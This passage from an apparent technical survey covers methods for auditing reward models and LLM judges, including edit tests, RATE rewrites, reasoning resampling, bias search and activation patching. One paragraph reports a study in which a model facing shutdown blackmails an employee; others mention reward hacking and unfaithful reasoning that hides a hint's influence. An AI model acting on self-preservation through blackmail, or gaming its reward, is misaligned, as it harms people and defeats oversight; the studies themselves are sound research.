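Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o edit solutions and compared the scores before and after. Paraphrasing lowered the average score by 0.01 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 0.02 for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model. Inserting a false assumption lowered it by 0.78 and 0.15, respectively. They conclude that process reward models act as fluency detectors, partly because many corrupted solutions kept high scores. But the Qwen model's average fall of 0.78, compared with 0.01 for paraphrasing, suggests that it often detects this kind of error.

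The smaller fall for Skywork is hard to interpret. The example of this edit adds an assumption that two numbers are greater than 20, and the solution then proceeds "accordingly". If nothing later uses the assumption, the answer stays right. The Qwen model scores a solution by its worst step, so a single bad sentence should lower the score. Skywork's score is its estimate after the last step, when the solution may have reached the right answer anyway. The gap between 0.78 and 0.15 could therefore come largely from this difference in scoring.

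There are also two reasons to be cautious about the numbers. First, Tiwari and colleagues inspected pairs by hand if the score had changed by more than 0.5, and dropped those with other problems. Paraphrases that caused a large change were therefore more likely to be excluded, which would make the models look steadier than they are. Second, the average falls for swapped questions are 0.20 for Skywork and 0.32 for Qwen, which don't match the sharp fall for Skywork (typically about 0.8) and the near-absence of one for Qwen mentioned earlier.

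Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, made edits that should leave correctness alone. They restated steps, reordered steps that don't depend on each other, and added phrases such as "clearly". They applied these edits to 4,687 solutions, about half of which contained a deliberate error, and measured how far the correlation between score and correctness fell:

| Model | Original correlation | Fall, restated steps | Fall, reordered steps | Fall, confident phrases |
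|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3 as a judge | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

These results are hard to explain as a general reaction to odd text, because Math-Shepherd's correlation fell by only 0.012 when Shihab and colleagues inserted neutral filler as a control. Deletion tests rarely include a control like this, though they easily could. Some of the effect of reordering may be legitimate. In a sample that three annotators checked, 11.3% of the reordered solutions were no longer valid. At that rate, about 565 of the original 5,000 would be invalid, but Shihab and colleagues removed only 313 solutions for all reasons combined.

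Restating steps can also change a score through arithmetic alone. If a solution's score is the average of its $k$ step scores, then adding $m$ steps changes it by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the original average and $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ is the average for the added steps. (This assumes that the original steps keep their scores.) Adding two restatements that score 0.95 to five steps that average 0.80 raises the average by 0.04. Under a minimum rule the score would not change, and under the product rule it would fall by about 10%. An auditor who adds or deletes steps should therefore look at the individual step scores as well as the total.

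Researchers disagree about whether a restated step should lose marks. Shihab and colleagues treat any change in the score as unjustified, while *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) counts redundancy as a flaw that a process reward model should detect. Most of its 6,216 cases are correct solutions into which GPT-4o wrote some flaw. One type of flaw is a missing prerequisite, which is close to what deletion produces. Open process reward models averaged 54.4 on these cases and the best scored 60.9, while people scored 81.6. Guessing gives about 50 on the benchmark as a whole. So a process reward model may hardly react to a deleted step because it fails to detect the gap, rather than because the step was unimportant.

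Many of these models accept most steps, whether correct or not. Song, Su and colleagues found that ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of correct steps but rejected only 21.2% of wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the training data. In the dataset from Lightman and colleagues, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. An evaluator like this will pass any paraphrase test because it would accept a step in almost any form, so invariance to paraphrase is only worth reporting alongside sensitivity to errors.

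Language-model judges have trouble with missing steps too. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions in which human labellers had approved every step and deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle. They asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini to rate completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% gone, the average rating was still about 3. Completeness ratings should fall when steps are deleted, so the small change is a failure by the judges and doesn't measure how much the steps matter to the solution.

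They also replaced one step with a plausible but illogical version. When the judges saw the solution up to that step, DeepSeek detected 94.7% of the replacements, o4-mini 92.0% and GPT-4.1 82.7%. But DeepSeek also rejected 29.6% of the original steps, while o4-mini rejected 10.4% and GPT-4.1 11.4%. When the judges looked for an error in a complete solution, they flagged 40% to 55% of the intact ones. Without the intact solutions as a control, the detection rates would have made the judges look more accurate than they were.

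Each of these studies had a language model write errors on request instead of using the generator's own mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues warn that synthetic edits can leave superficial traces that a model may exploit. An evaluator could therefore detect inserted errors but miss ordinary ones, which is the main argument for resampling.

### Editing a judge's own reasoning

Many judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. An auditor can edit this reasoning and leave the solution unchanged to test whether the verdict depends on the written reasoning. The approach goes back to a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, who, according to Mittal and Arike, cut a model's reasoning short or corrupted it and checked whether the answer changed.

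The crudest ablation removes the reasoning altogether by asking for a verdict straight away. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), this generally made judgments less consistent. On difficult comparisons, Qwen3-30B got 52% worse, but a few of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly. Asking for a direct verdict is normal, so unfamiliarity with the prompt is unlikely to explain much of this. But a judge could need to write out its reasoning in order to be consistent and still reach its verdict for reasons other than the ones it writes down.

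There is some evidence that judges' verdicts don't always follow from the reasoning they write. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim and then gave a verdict. When a judge chose one side of a claim whose correct label was "conflicting", its list usually contained evidence for the other side. This was less common for the two open-weight judges, at 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 cases. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also reports that judges reach correct verdicts for incorrect reasons, but it measures whether their reasons agree with human reasons, not what caused the verdicts.

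*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. Seven open-weight models had to justify legal verdicts by naming the statute or precedent that governed the case, and they named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of their responses. Replacing the named authority with an unrelated one changed the verdict in 0% to 21.7% of cases on one benchmark and 30% to 76.7% on two others. The models may have ignored the unrelated authority because they were unlikely to have written it at that point, so the unchanged verdicts don't establish that the original authority had no effect.

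Inserting a mistake has the same problem. If a judge's reasoning contains "4 × 6 = 26" and the verdict doesn't change, the verdict may not depend on the reasoning, or the judge may have corrected the error.

### Resampling the reasoning

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared truncation with resampling on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose 10 competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect attempt at each. For truncation, they stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, 100 times. For resampling, they let it continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after. They kept the continuations in which a sentence $T_i$ with a different meaning had replaced the original sentence $S_i$, and defined the importance of $S_i$ as

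$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

where $A'$ is the final answer after a replacement, $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence in place, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different the two distributions are. If a sentence in a judge's reasoning makes it say "correct" 90% of the time, and replacing the sentence reduces this to 50%, the importance is 0.51.

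Calculations scored as most important under truncation, while sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt and backtracked scored highest under resampling. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a calculation may change the forced answer even though an earlier plan had already made the calculation inevitable. Truncation also undervalues the plan, because the model has to answer before it can carry the plan out. If a judge writes "I will solve the problem myself and compare", truncation might show no effect at that sentence even if everything later depends on it.

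In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested hand-made edits in a scenario where a model about to be shut down can blackmail an employee. They inserted sentences that might discourage the blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context, and the effects of all three kinds clustered near zero. The effects were much larger when the model itself produced a sentence of the same type at that point during resampling, and some types stopped the blackmail entirely. The model continued as if the sentence were absent after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the resampled ones.

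This is good evidence that hand-made edits can understate the effect of reasoning, though unfamiliarity may not be the whole cause. Macar and colleagues matched the sentences by type, using how similar their meanings were, but a sentence written for the exact situation could still be more specific than a stock phrase, and so more persuasive.

They also found that models often repeat an idea after it is removed, so they resampled until the idea stayed away and called the number of attempts its resilience. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their importance when entirely removed was only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan were harder to remove and mattered more. An auditor who deletes "the box holds 6 pencils" from a judge's reasoning could find no effect only because the judge writes it again two sentences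 later.

### From reasoning models to judges

Of these experiments, the closest to judging had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job candidate. Macar and colleagues generated 500 reasoning traces for each version of a CV, continued each trace once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences to estimate their effects. For one CV, remarking that the candidate was bilingual lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. For another, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview raised it by 7.5 points. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. So the sentence that best predicts a judge's verdict may have little effect on it.

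The case for resampling is weaker for judges of mathematics. When Macar and colleagues repeated the insertions on maths problems, the model ignored 32.3% of the resampled sentences and only 9.2% of the handwritten ones, the reverse of the blackmail result. The average local effect was still slightly larger for resampled sentences, at 3.84 against 3.49 on a five-point scale. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. If so, inserting "4 × 6 = 26" into a judge's reasoning may be a fairer test than inserting an unrelated statute into a legal opinion.

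Resampling also needs outcomes that vary. These studies used maths problems and CVs on which the model was undecided, but a judge may call the correct pencil solution correct every time. No sentence in its reasoning would then appear important, whether the judge ignores the reasoning or reliably reaches the same conclusion by several routes. Resampling also takes a lot of computation. The reasoning in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations per sentence means about 14,000 for a single example. Finally, the auditor must be able to make the judge continue from a given sentence, which a company's interface may not allow.

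Resampling can still reveal influences that a judge never mentions. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed judges the same pairs of summaries with true, false or no labels for who had written them. The labels substantially affected the judges' choices and explanations, but this comparison doesn't show where in the reasoning the effect occurs. A method from Macar and colleagues could. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer, and picked 40 reasoning traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then placed the opening sentences of each trace after the same question without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and repeated this with longer and longer openings. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the openings grew, so the hint had biased many small choices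 along the way.

An auditor could do the same with a judge's reasoning about a mislabelled summary. This would work less well for changes to the question itself, because the reasoning usually repeats details from the question. A judge's reasoning about the pencil problem will usually mention the 6 pencils, so pasting it under a question with 8 would create an obvious contradiction, which the judge might notice and correct.

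## Rewriting one attribute of the response

An auditor can delete a question or a reasoning step, but not a response's length, tone or sentiment. Every response has some length, and cutting the words that set the tone also cuts content. To test whether the score depends on such an attribute, the auditor needs a second version of the response that differs only in that attribute, such as one that is longer or less cheerful. Nobody can write such versions perfectly, so the validity of the test depends largely on what else changes.

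### Why natural responses are a poor comparison

The cheapest approach uses responses that already exist. The auditor labels each one $w = 1$ if it has the attribute and $w = 0$ if it doesn't, and subtracts the average scores:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \text{mean}(r \mid w = 1) - \text{mean}(r \mid w = 0)$$

Suppose an evaluator ignores length and gives 0.9 to correct solutions and 0.1 to wrong ones. If 80% of the long solutions are correct but only 50% of the short ones are, long solutions average 0.74 and short ones 0.50. Length appears to raise the score by 0.24, and a larger sample would make the auditor more confident in this false conclusion. Comparing only correct solutions would fix this example, but length also correlates with formatting, vocabulary and many other attributes that the auditor may not have thought of.

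A language model can instead rewrite each response with an instruction such as "make this longer and change nothing else", but it usually changes other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever attribute they ask it to change. An auditor who compares the original with the rewrite therefore measures the combined effect of the attribute and the corrections.

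### Rewriting twice

RATE (the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) deals with this by comparing two rewrites and ignoring the original's score:

1. Label each response for the attribute.
2. Have a language model rewrite it to the opposite value and change nothing else.
3. Have the model rewrite the result back to the original value.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.

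Let $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that gives the attribute the value $w$. The estimate for one response is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} r(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - r(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } w = 1 \\ r(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - r(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } w = 0 \end{cases}$$

Averaging over the responses with $w = 1$ gives the attribute's effect among responses that had it, and averaging over the others gives its effect among those that lacked it. These effects can differ. For example, padding a terse answer may change the score by a different amount than trimming a long one. Averaging over all responses gives the overall effect.

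In one example, the attribute is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. The original begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scores −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite starts with a consonant ("Great to see some of my favorite stars") but also corrects the typos, and it scores −5.6. A second rewrite starts with a vowel again ("It was great") and also scores −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, wrongly suggesting that starting with a vowel lowers the score substantially. Comparing the two rewrites gives zero, because neither has typos.

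The same thing can happen with changes of meaning. In another review, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to add an initial vowel, then to "My ex-girlfriend" to remove it. Both rewrites contain the mistaken "ex-", and they score −5.2 and −5.1.

### When the side effects cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimates are right on average under two assumptions. They describe a response by the target attribute $W$, the features $Z$ that rewriting never changes (such as the topic) and the features $\xi$ that it may change (such as typos). They first assume that each rewrite replaces $\xi$ with a random draw from one distribution, the same in both directions. They also assume that the score is a sum:

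$$r = f(x, W, Z) + g(x, \xi)$$

If $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ are the draws from the two rewrites, the expected difference is

$$f(x,1,Z) + \mathbb{E}\,g(x,\xi'') - f(x,0,Z) - \mathbb{E}\,g(x,\xi') = f(x,1,Z) - f(x,0,Z)$$

The side effects need not be identical in every pair, as long as they have the same average effect on the score.

The first assumption seems doubtful for length. A model may add examples or facts when it lengthens an answer and cut them when it shortens one. If the extra information in the longer versions raises the evaluator's score by 0.3, RATE counts that 0.3 as an effect of length, even if the evaluator doesn't respond to length itself.

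Side effects can also accumulate. Suppose the polish added by each rewrite raises the score by 0.2. The second rewrite then gains 0.2 more from polish than the first, so the estimate is 0.2 too high for responses that started with the attribute and 0.2 too low for those that started without it. These errors cancel in the overall average only if the two groups are the same size.

The second assumption rules out interactions. If an evaluator penalises a negative tone only in sloppy text, RATE could miss the penalty, because a language model has cleaned up both versions it compares. RATE therefore estimates the attribute's effect in cleaned-up text.

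Sometimes the second rewrite doesn't restore the attribute to its original level. One original answer calls bouillabaisse "one great example" of a seafood soup, but its label is "not positive". The first rewrite calls the soup "wonderful" and the second calls it "disappointing". The three versions score 0.100, 0.102 and 0.051. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.002, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives 0.052. The estimates differ mostly because RATE compares praise with criticism instead of with the mildly favourable original. Reber and colleagues recommend reading a sample of the rewrites to catch attributes that are poorly defined for the data.

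### Tests with known effects and real reward models

To check the method, Reber and colleagues added typos only to the film reviews that start with a vowel and scored the reviews with FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3. As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates of the vowel's effect became more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. The test favoured RATE, though, because a rewriter that fixes typos in both directions automatically satisfies the first assumption.

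A second test measured how much a review's length affects a sentiment classifier's score. This effect should also be close to zero. The researchers resampled the reviews until every positive one was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate changed a lot, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and the RATE estimate hardly moved. A third test measured the effect of helpfulness on scores from the reward model ArmoRM. Nobody knows the true effect, but it should not depend on how often helpful answers in the sample are also complex. As the researchers increased the correlation between helpfulness and complexity, the RATE estimate stayed almost constant while the naive estimate grew.

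On several leading reward models, the naive method estimated much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported "length bias" of reward models may be an artefact of naive comparisons. NCSOFT's developers had tried to remove several biases of an earlier reward model, FsfairX, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, their new model improved less on length than it first appeared to, and it may penalise complexity.

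The printed examples show how much the second rewrite can matter. ArmoRM gave 0.117 to a forum answer about the history of video games, written without capital letters. A longer rewrite scored 0.155, and shortening that rewrite lowered the score only to 0.147. The estimated effect of length is therefore 0.038 with the single rewrite and 0.007 with RATE. Across all eight randomly chosen examples for length, the two estimates average 0.019 and 0.002. Eight examples are far too few to estimate the effect, but in these eight, most of the apparent benefit of length came from something else.

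### Searching for attributes automatically

RATE can only test attributes that someone has thought of. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses language models to propose attributes to test. One model reads several responses to the same prompt with their scores and suggests attributes that the higher-scoring ones share. Another model adds each attribute to other responses with as few changes as possible. The researchers record the average change in reward and how often a judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) prefers the edited version. They keep the attributes that raise the reward most and that the judge prefers least often, have a model suggest variations, and repeat. An attribute counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward but the judge prefers the edited version less than half the time.

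They applied this to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led a standard benchmark at the time. This model was trained on preferences, unlike the Skywork process reward models in earlier sections. The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates in seven of them. On new prompts, 10 of the 17 passed strict significance tests for both the reward model and the judge.

The oddest finding was that triple spaces between words raised the reward by 0.41, although the judge preferred the edited version only 3% of the time. The search found this through a typo in one sampled response. Adding spelling errors lowered the reward by 0.40 and repeating words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spacing raised it by 0.91. A more worrying finding was that invented details in answers about events that never happened raised the reward by 2.52. The judge preferred answers with these details 15.6% of the time.

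Some preferences appeared only for certain prompts. The reward model favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of 512 prompts, so an average over many topics can hide a strong effect in one of them.

Wang and colleagues define the effect of a feature as the difference in reward between two rewrites, one with the feature and one without. To save money, they used the original as the version without it, since most originals lacked the feature. Their estimates may therefore include the effects of other changes the rewriter made, such as correcting typos. This tidying could inflate the smaller effects, but it can't explain all the results, because some edits by the same rewriter lowered the reward. In the final tests, they used rewriters from three companies to make the side effects less similar. This helps if one rewriter has an unusual habit, but not if all three share a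 habit such as correcting typos.

### Testing explanations by adding and removing

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to explain why one response scored higher than another. An explanation might be that the better-scoring response "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". They test each explanation by adding the feature it cites to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. They then train the model to favour explanations that pass both tests over ones that don't.

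They evaluated it on 300 new response pairs for each of three reward models, with three explanations per pair. For FsfairX, 48.4% of the explanations from their 4-billion-parameter explainer passed both tests, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's and 32.3% of their own explainer's before it was trained on test results. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, at most about a quarter would pass. The training clearly helps, but more than half of even the best explainer's explanations fail, either because they are wrong or because the edits don't work.

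The tests check only the direction of each change, and they are easier to pass than they seem because the responses are not a random sample. A low-scoring response often has an obvious flaw, so an edit that happens to repair it will raise the score whatever feature the edit was meant to add. Many edits to a high-scoring response could likewise make it worse. An unrelated edit to the same responses would be a useful control, as a paraphrase is for reasoning steps.

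He and colleagues checked whether their edits were minimal. A language model first confirms that the feature distinguishes the two responses and marks the words that show it, and the rewriter then edits around those words. On 50 pairs, two judges, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, gave the edits average scores between 9.19 and 9.60 out of 10. Without the marked words, the scores for adding a feature were almost as high (9.38 and 9.44), but the scores for removing one fell to 7.97 and 8.43.

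These high scores are less reassuring beside the three examples that He and colleagues print from this check. All three additions also repaired something else:

| Feature to add | What else the edit changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the source of the information | Corrected "system" to "systems" | −1.82 | −0.62 |
| Answers directly before giving context | Gave a clear, correct answer to a response that contradicted itself | 0.30 | 3.03 |
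| Asks which type of wave the user means | Deleted an irrelevant question about the moon | −4.16 | −1.69 |

In the second example, the user asks why cattle can fly. The original response says both that cattle have wings or the ability to fly and that they can't fly naturally. The edit adds "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start. The score rises by 2.7, but part of the rise probably comes from getting the answer right. In another test of the same feature, moving a correct answer from the beginning of a different response to the end lowered the score by only 1.3.

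### When the editor or the checker shares the evaluator's biases

GPT-5-mini wrote the edits in this check and was one of two judges of their quality. The other judge came from the same company. Wang and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini to check edits, although it was one of their three rewriters. A model that misses a side effect when writing an edit may well miss it again when checking.

A rewriter's side effects matter most when the evaluator responds to them. Suppose an auditor asks for clearer versions of solutions to the pencil problem, and the rewriter also makes them more confident. When asked to make a solution less clear, it adds hedges. An evaluator that rewards confidence by 1 point and ignores clarity will appear to reward clarity by 1 point. RATE does not correct this, because confidence still rises and falls with clarity. A checker that also treats confidence as part of clarity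 will approve the edits, and several rewriters with the same side effect will give similar estimates.

When a judge decides what counts as a bias, the search can only find preferences on which the judge and the reward model disagree. If the reward model and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, both favour confident wording, the judge will prefer responses edited to include it more than half the time, and the search will discard that feature. Wang and colleagues also removed candidates that people would not find undesirable, but a person can't restore a candidate that the search has already dropped.

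A short program can do some checks without a language model. It can count words, typos and hedging phrases in both versions and, for mathematics, confirm that all the numbers are unchanged. An auditor can then see whether the effect remains among pairs whose counts match. For tone or helpfulness, people would have to read at least a sample of the edits.

### An audit holds for the responses it sampled

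Even perfect edits would only show an attribute's effect in the responses that the auditor edited. A preference for triple spaces does no harm if no model ever writes them, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning may never find some of the biases they report. Conversely, an effect that is small in the audit sample can be important among the responses that selection or training produces.

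Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrate this with a published correction for length bias. The correction fits a smooth curve of reward against length over all responses and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. An audit of the pooled data would call this a success. But best-of-N chooses among responses to the same prompt, where the correlations behaved quite differently. Here are the average correlations within prompts for the four most recent reward models:

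| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |

On AlpacaEval, three of the four ended with a stronger correlation than they started with, now in favour of shorter responses. The first had favoured shorter responses from the start. On GSM8K, all four ended with a stronger correlation in favour of longer responses.

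For example, suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and another has responses of 300 and 400 words that both score 3. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but the best-fitting line over all four responses rises by 0.8 per 100 words. Subtracting that line leaves adjusted scores of 0.2 and −0.6 for the first prompt, and 0.6 and −0.2 for the second. The correlation between length and adjusted score is now zero over all four responses, but the shorter response scores 0.8 higher under both prompts.

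The correlations within prompts don't establish that length itself affects the score, and a longer solution to a maths problem may deserve a higher one. But some selections got worse after the correction. With the Allen AI model, best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. On AlpacaEval, the responses chosen by two of the corrected models lost slightly more often than they won against those chosen without the correction. Another published correction, which estimates the effect of length from long and short responses to the same prompt, brought the AlpacaEval correlations within prompts closer to zero for all five models and improved the selected responses for four of them.

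Lamparth and colleagues also prove that audit data alone can't guarantee that a correction will work, even if they include the true quality of every response. In their example, the reward is the sum of length, another irrelevant feature and true quality, and the correction removes length. None of the three are correlated in the audit data. For reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model, the correction changes average quality by

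$$\Delta J = -\frac{\rho}{\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between length and quality in the starting model's own responses. If $\rho$ is −0.5, the correction raises quality by $0.5/\beta$, and if $\rho$ is 0.5, it lowers quality by the same amount. The audit is identical in both cases.

Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on rewards from the same Skywork model that Wang and colleagues had audited, minus a penalty for length. With the strongest penalty, the average response was 170 tokens long, compared with 204 without a penalty. The language model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, but its accuracy on open factual questions was 41% instead of 56%, while its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Lamparth and colleagues think the model learned to get reward through confidence instead of length. That is plausible, since a length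 penalty discourages hedging, but they did not measure whether the reward model favoured confidence in these responses. The penalty may also have damaged the answers more directly.

They recommend repeating the audit on responses that best-of-N or a short training run produces, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An auditor could apply RATE to the same responses, which would test the attribute's effect on the kind of responses the evaluator scores in practice.

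### Training on the edits

Developers can also use edits of this kind as training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes a method called CROME, in which a language model lists the attributes that should matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Its training also includes question swaps, in which two answers appear under an unrelated question with the label "tie". For these pairs the loss is

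$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest when $\Delta$ is zero. This discourages the behaviour that Mao and colleagues found, where a reward model compares two responses in much the same way whatever the prompt.

CROME raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8% for one type of reward model. Accuracy rose more, from 63.5% to 83.2%, on 761 pairs in which the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. This suggests that the trained model depends less on length, perhaps partly because some of the rewrites make answers more concise. These results don't show how much any existing reward model depends on length, because CROME creates a different evaluator, as the counterfactual training of Hase and colleagues does.

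When He and colleagues used their explanations to remove biases, they added suspect features to rejected responses and trained the reward models to keep rejecting them. On a benchmark of reward hacking, FsfairX improved from 70.2% to 77.8%, but training on an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%. So more than half of the improvement may have come from extra training of any kind.

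An evaluator trained this way needs a new audit, preferably with edits from a different rewriter, because it may have learned to recognise the style of its training edits. The audit should also cover attributes that the training did not target. On *reWordBench*, CROME improved accuracy for 21 of the 23 kinds of edit, but lowered it by 31.1% when the edit appended code to the response.

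## Tracing the question's effect inside the evaluator

Every test so far has used only the evaluator's input text and output score. An auditor who has its weights can also examine the computation between them. Suppose that changing the box size lowers the score of the correct pencil solution from 0.9 to 0.1. The evaluator used the question, but it may have followed the reasoning or only matched numbers. Tracing where the question's effect passes inside the evaluator may help to tell these explanations apart.

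### Attention weights

The cheapest internal evidence is attention. In each layer of a transformer, an attention head gives every position $i$ that it can read a weight $a_i$, and adds up what those positions offer:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The weights sum to one, and $v_i$ is a list of numbers computed from position $i$. The weights don't necessarily measure what the model uses.

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured attention in a reward model they trained on Anthropic's preference data. The context (the conversation before the response) received 5% to 22% of the attention, depending on the layers. Two special tokens, one at the start of the text and one between the context and the response, received 60% to 89%. They conclude that reward models give too little attention to the context.

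However, the response received only 6% to 20%. In six of the seven groups of layers, it got no more than the context did. The reward model can hardly be ignoring the response, so a small share of attention doesn't imply little use. (The context may be longer than the response, in which case its share per word would be lower.)

Attention weights can mislead for several reasons. The special token between the context and the response comes after the whole context, so its internal state could summarize the context, and attention to that token may be an indirect way of using it. The internal states of the response tokens can carry information about the question in the same way. The weights also leave out the size of $v_i$, and a large weight contributes almost nothing if $v_i$ is close to zero. Even information that a head moves may not affect the score.

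Dou and colleagues also removed increasing amounts of the context, starting from the beginning. The reward model picked the preferred response 72.0% of the time with the full context, 68.5% with the first 90% removed and 61.8% with the first 97% removed. This deletion test has the usual ambiguity. The results also suggest that the end of the context matters a good deal, since removing the next 7% lowered accuracy nearly twice as much as removing the first 90%. Their most direct evidence is a few cases in which they edited the context so that a good response no longer suited it. In one, the reward rose from 2.87 to 2.95 when it should have fallen, which supports their concern about neglected context without relying on attention.

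### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis replaces the weights with interventions. Let $M$ be some internal state, such as the output of one attention head at one position, and let $M(x)$ be its value when the question is $x$. The response $y$ stays the same throughout. Write $r(x,y;\,M \leftarrow m)$ for the score when the auditor runs the evaluator on $x$ and $y$ but sets $M$ to $m$. For a changed question $x'$, there are three effects:

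- Total effect: $r(x,y) - r(x',y)$.
- Indirect effect through $M$: $r(x',y;\,M \leftarrow M(x)) - r(x',y)$.
- Direct effect: $r(x,y;\,M \leftarrow M(x')) - r(x',y)$.

An ordinary question swap measures the total effect without access to the network's internal states. The indirect effect is measured by keeping the changed question but giving $M$ the value it would have had under the original. The direct effect is measured by restoring the original question everywhere except in $M$. "Direct" only means that the effect bypasses $M$, and it may well pass through other states. The direct and indirect effects often don't add up to the total.

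### Activation patching on a grader

Activation patching measures the indirect effect. Suppose a language-model judge reads the pencil problem and the correct solution and answers whether the solution is correct. Its score is the log-odds of "yes" against "no". The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Write two complete prompts of equal length. One says that a box holds 6 pencils and the other says 8. Each numeral is a single token, so every other word has the same position in both prompts.
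2. Run the judge on the original prompt and save its internal states. This is the clean run, and the score is +2.2, a 90% chance of "yes".
3. Run it on the changed prompt. The score is −2.2, or 10%.
4. Run the changed prompt again, but replace one state with its saved value. Suppose the auditor replaces the state after layer 15 at the "6" in "4 × 6 = 24", and the score is +0.66.

The share of the difference that this restores is

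$$\frac{0.66 - (-2.2)}{2.2 - (-2.2)} = \frac{2.86}{4.4} = 0.65$$

The response is word for word the same in both prompts, so any difference between the runs in the state at that "6" must come from the question. Restoring that state recovers 65% of the question's effect. The judge could be comparing the box size with the solution's first step at this point.

The auditor can repeat the last step for every layer and position, but some results will be true by construction. Restoring the numeral in the question before the first layer undoes the edit. Restoring the complete state at the last position after the last layer always recovers 100%, because the answer is computed from that state alone.

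In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend using a difference in log-odds as the score rather than a probability. A probability can't fall below zero, so it may hide states that lower the score when restored. If restoring another state lowered the judge's log-odds from −2.2 to −4.4, the share would be −50% in log-odds but only −11% in probabilities.

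### Patching studies of graders

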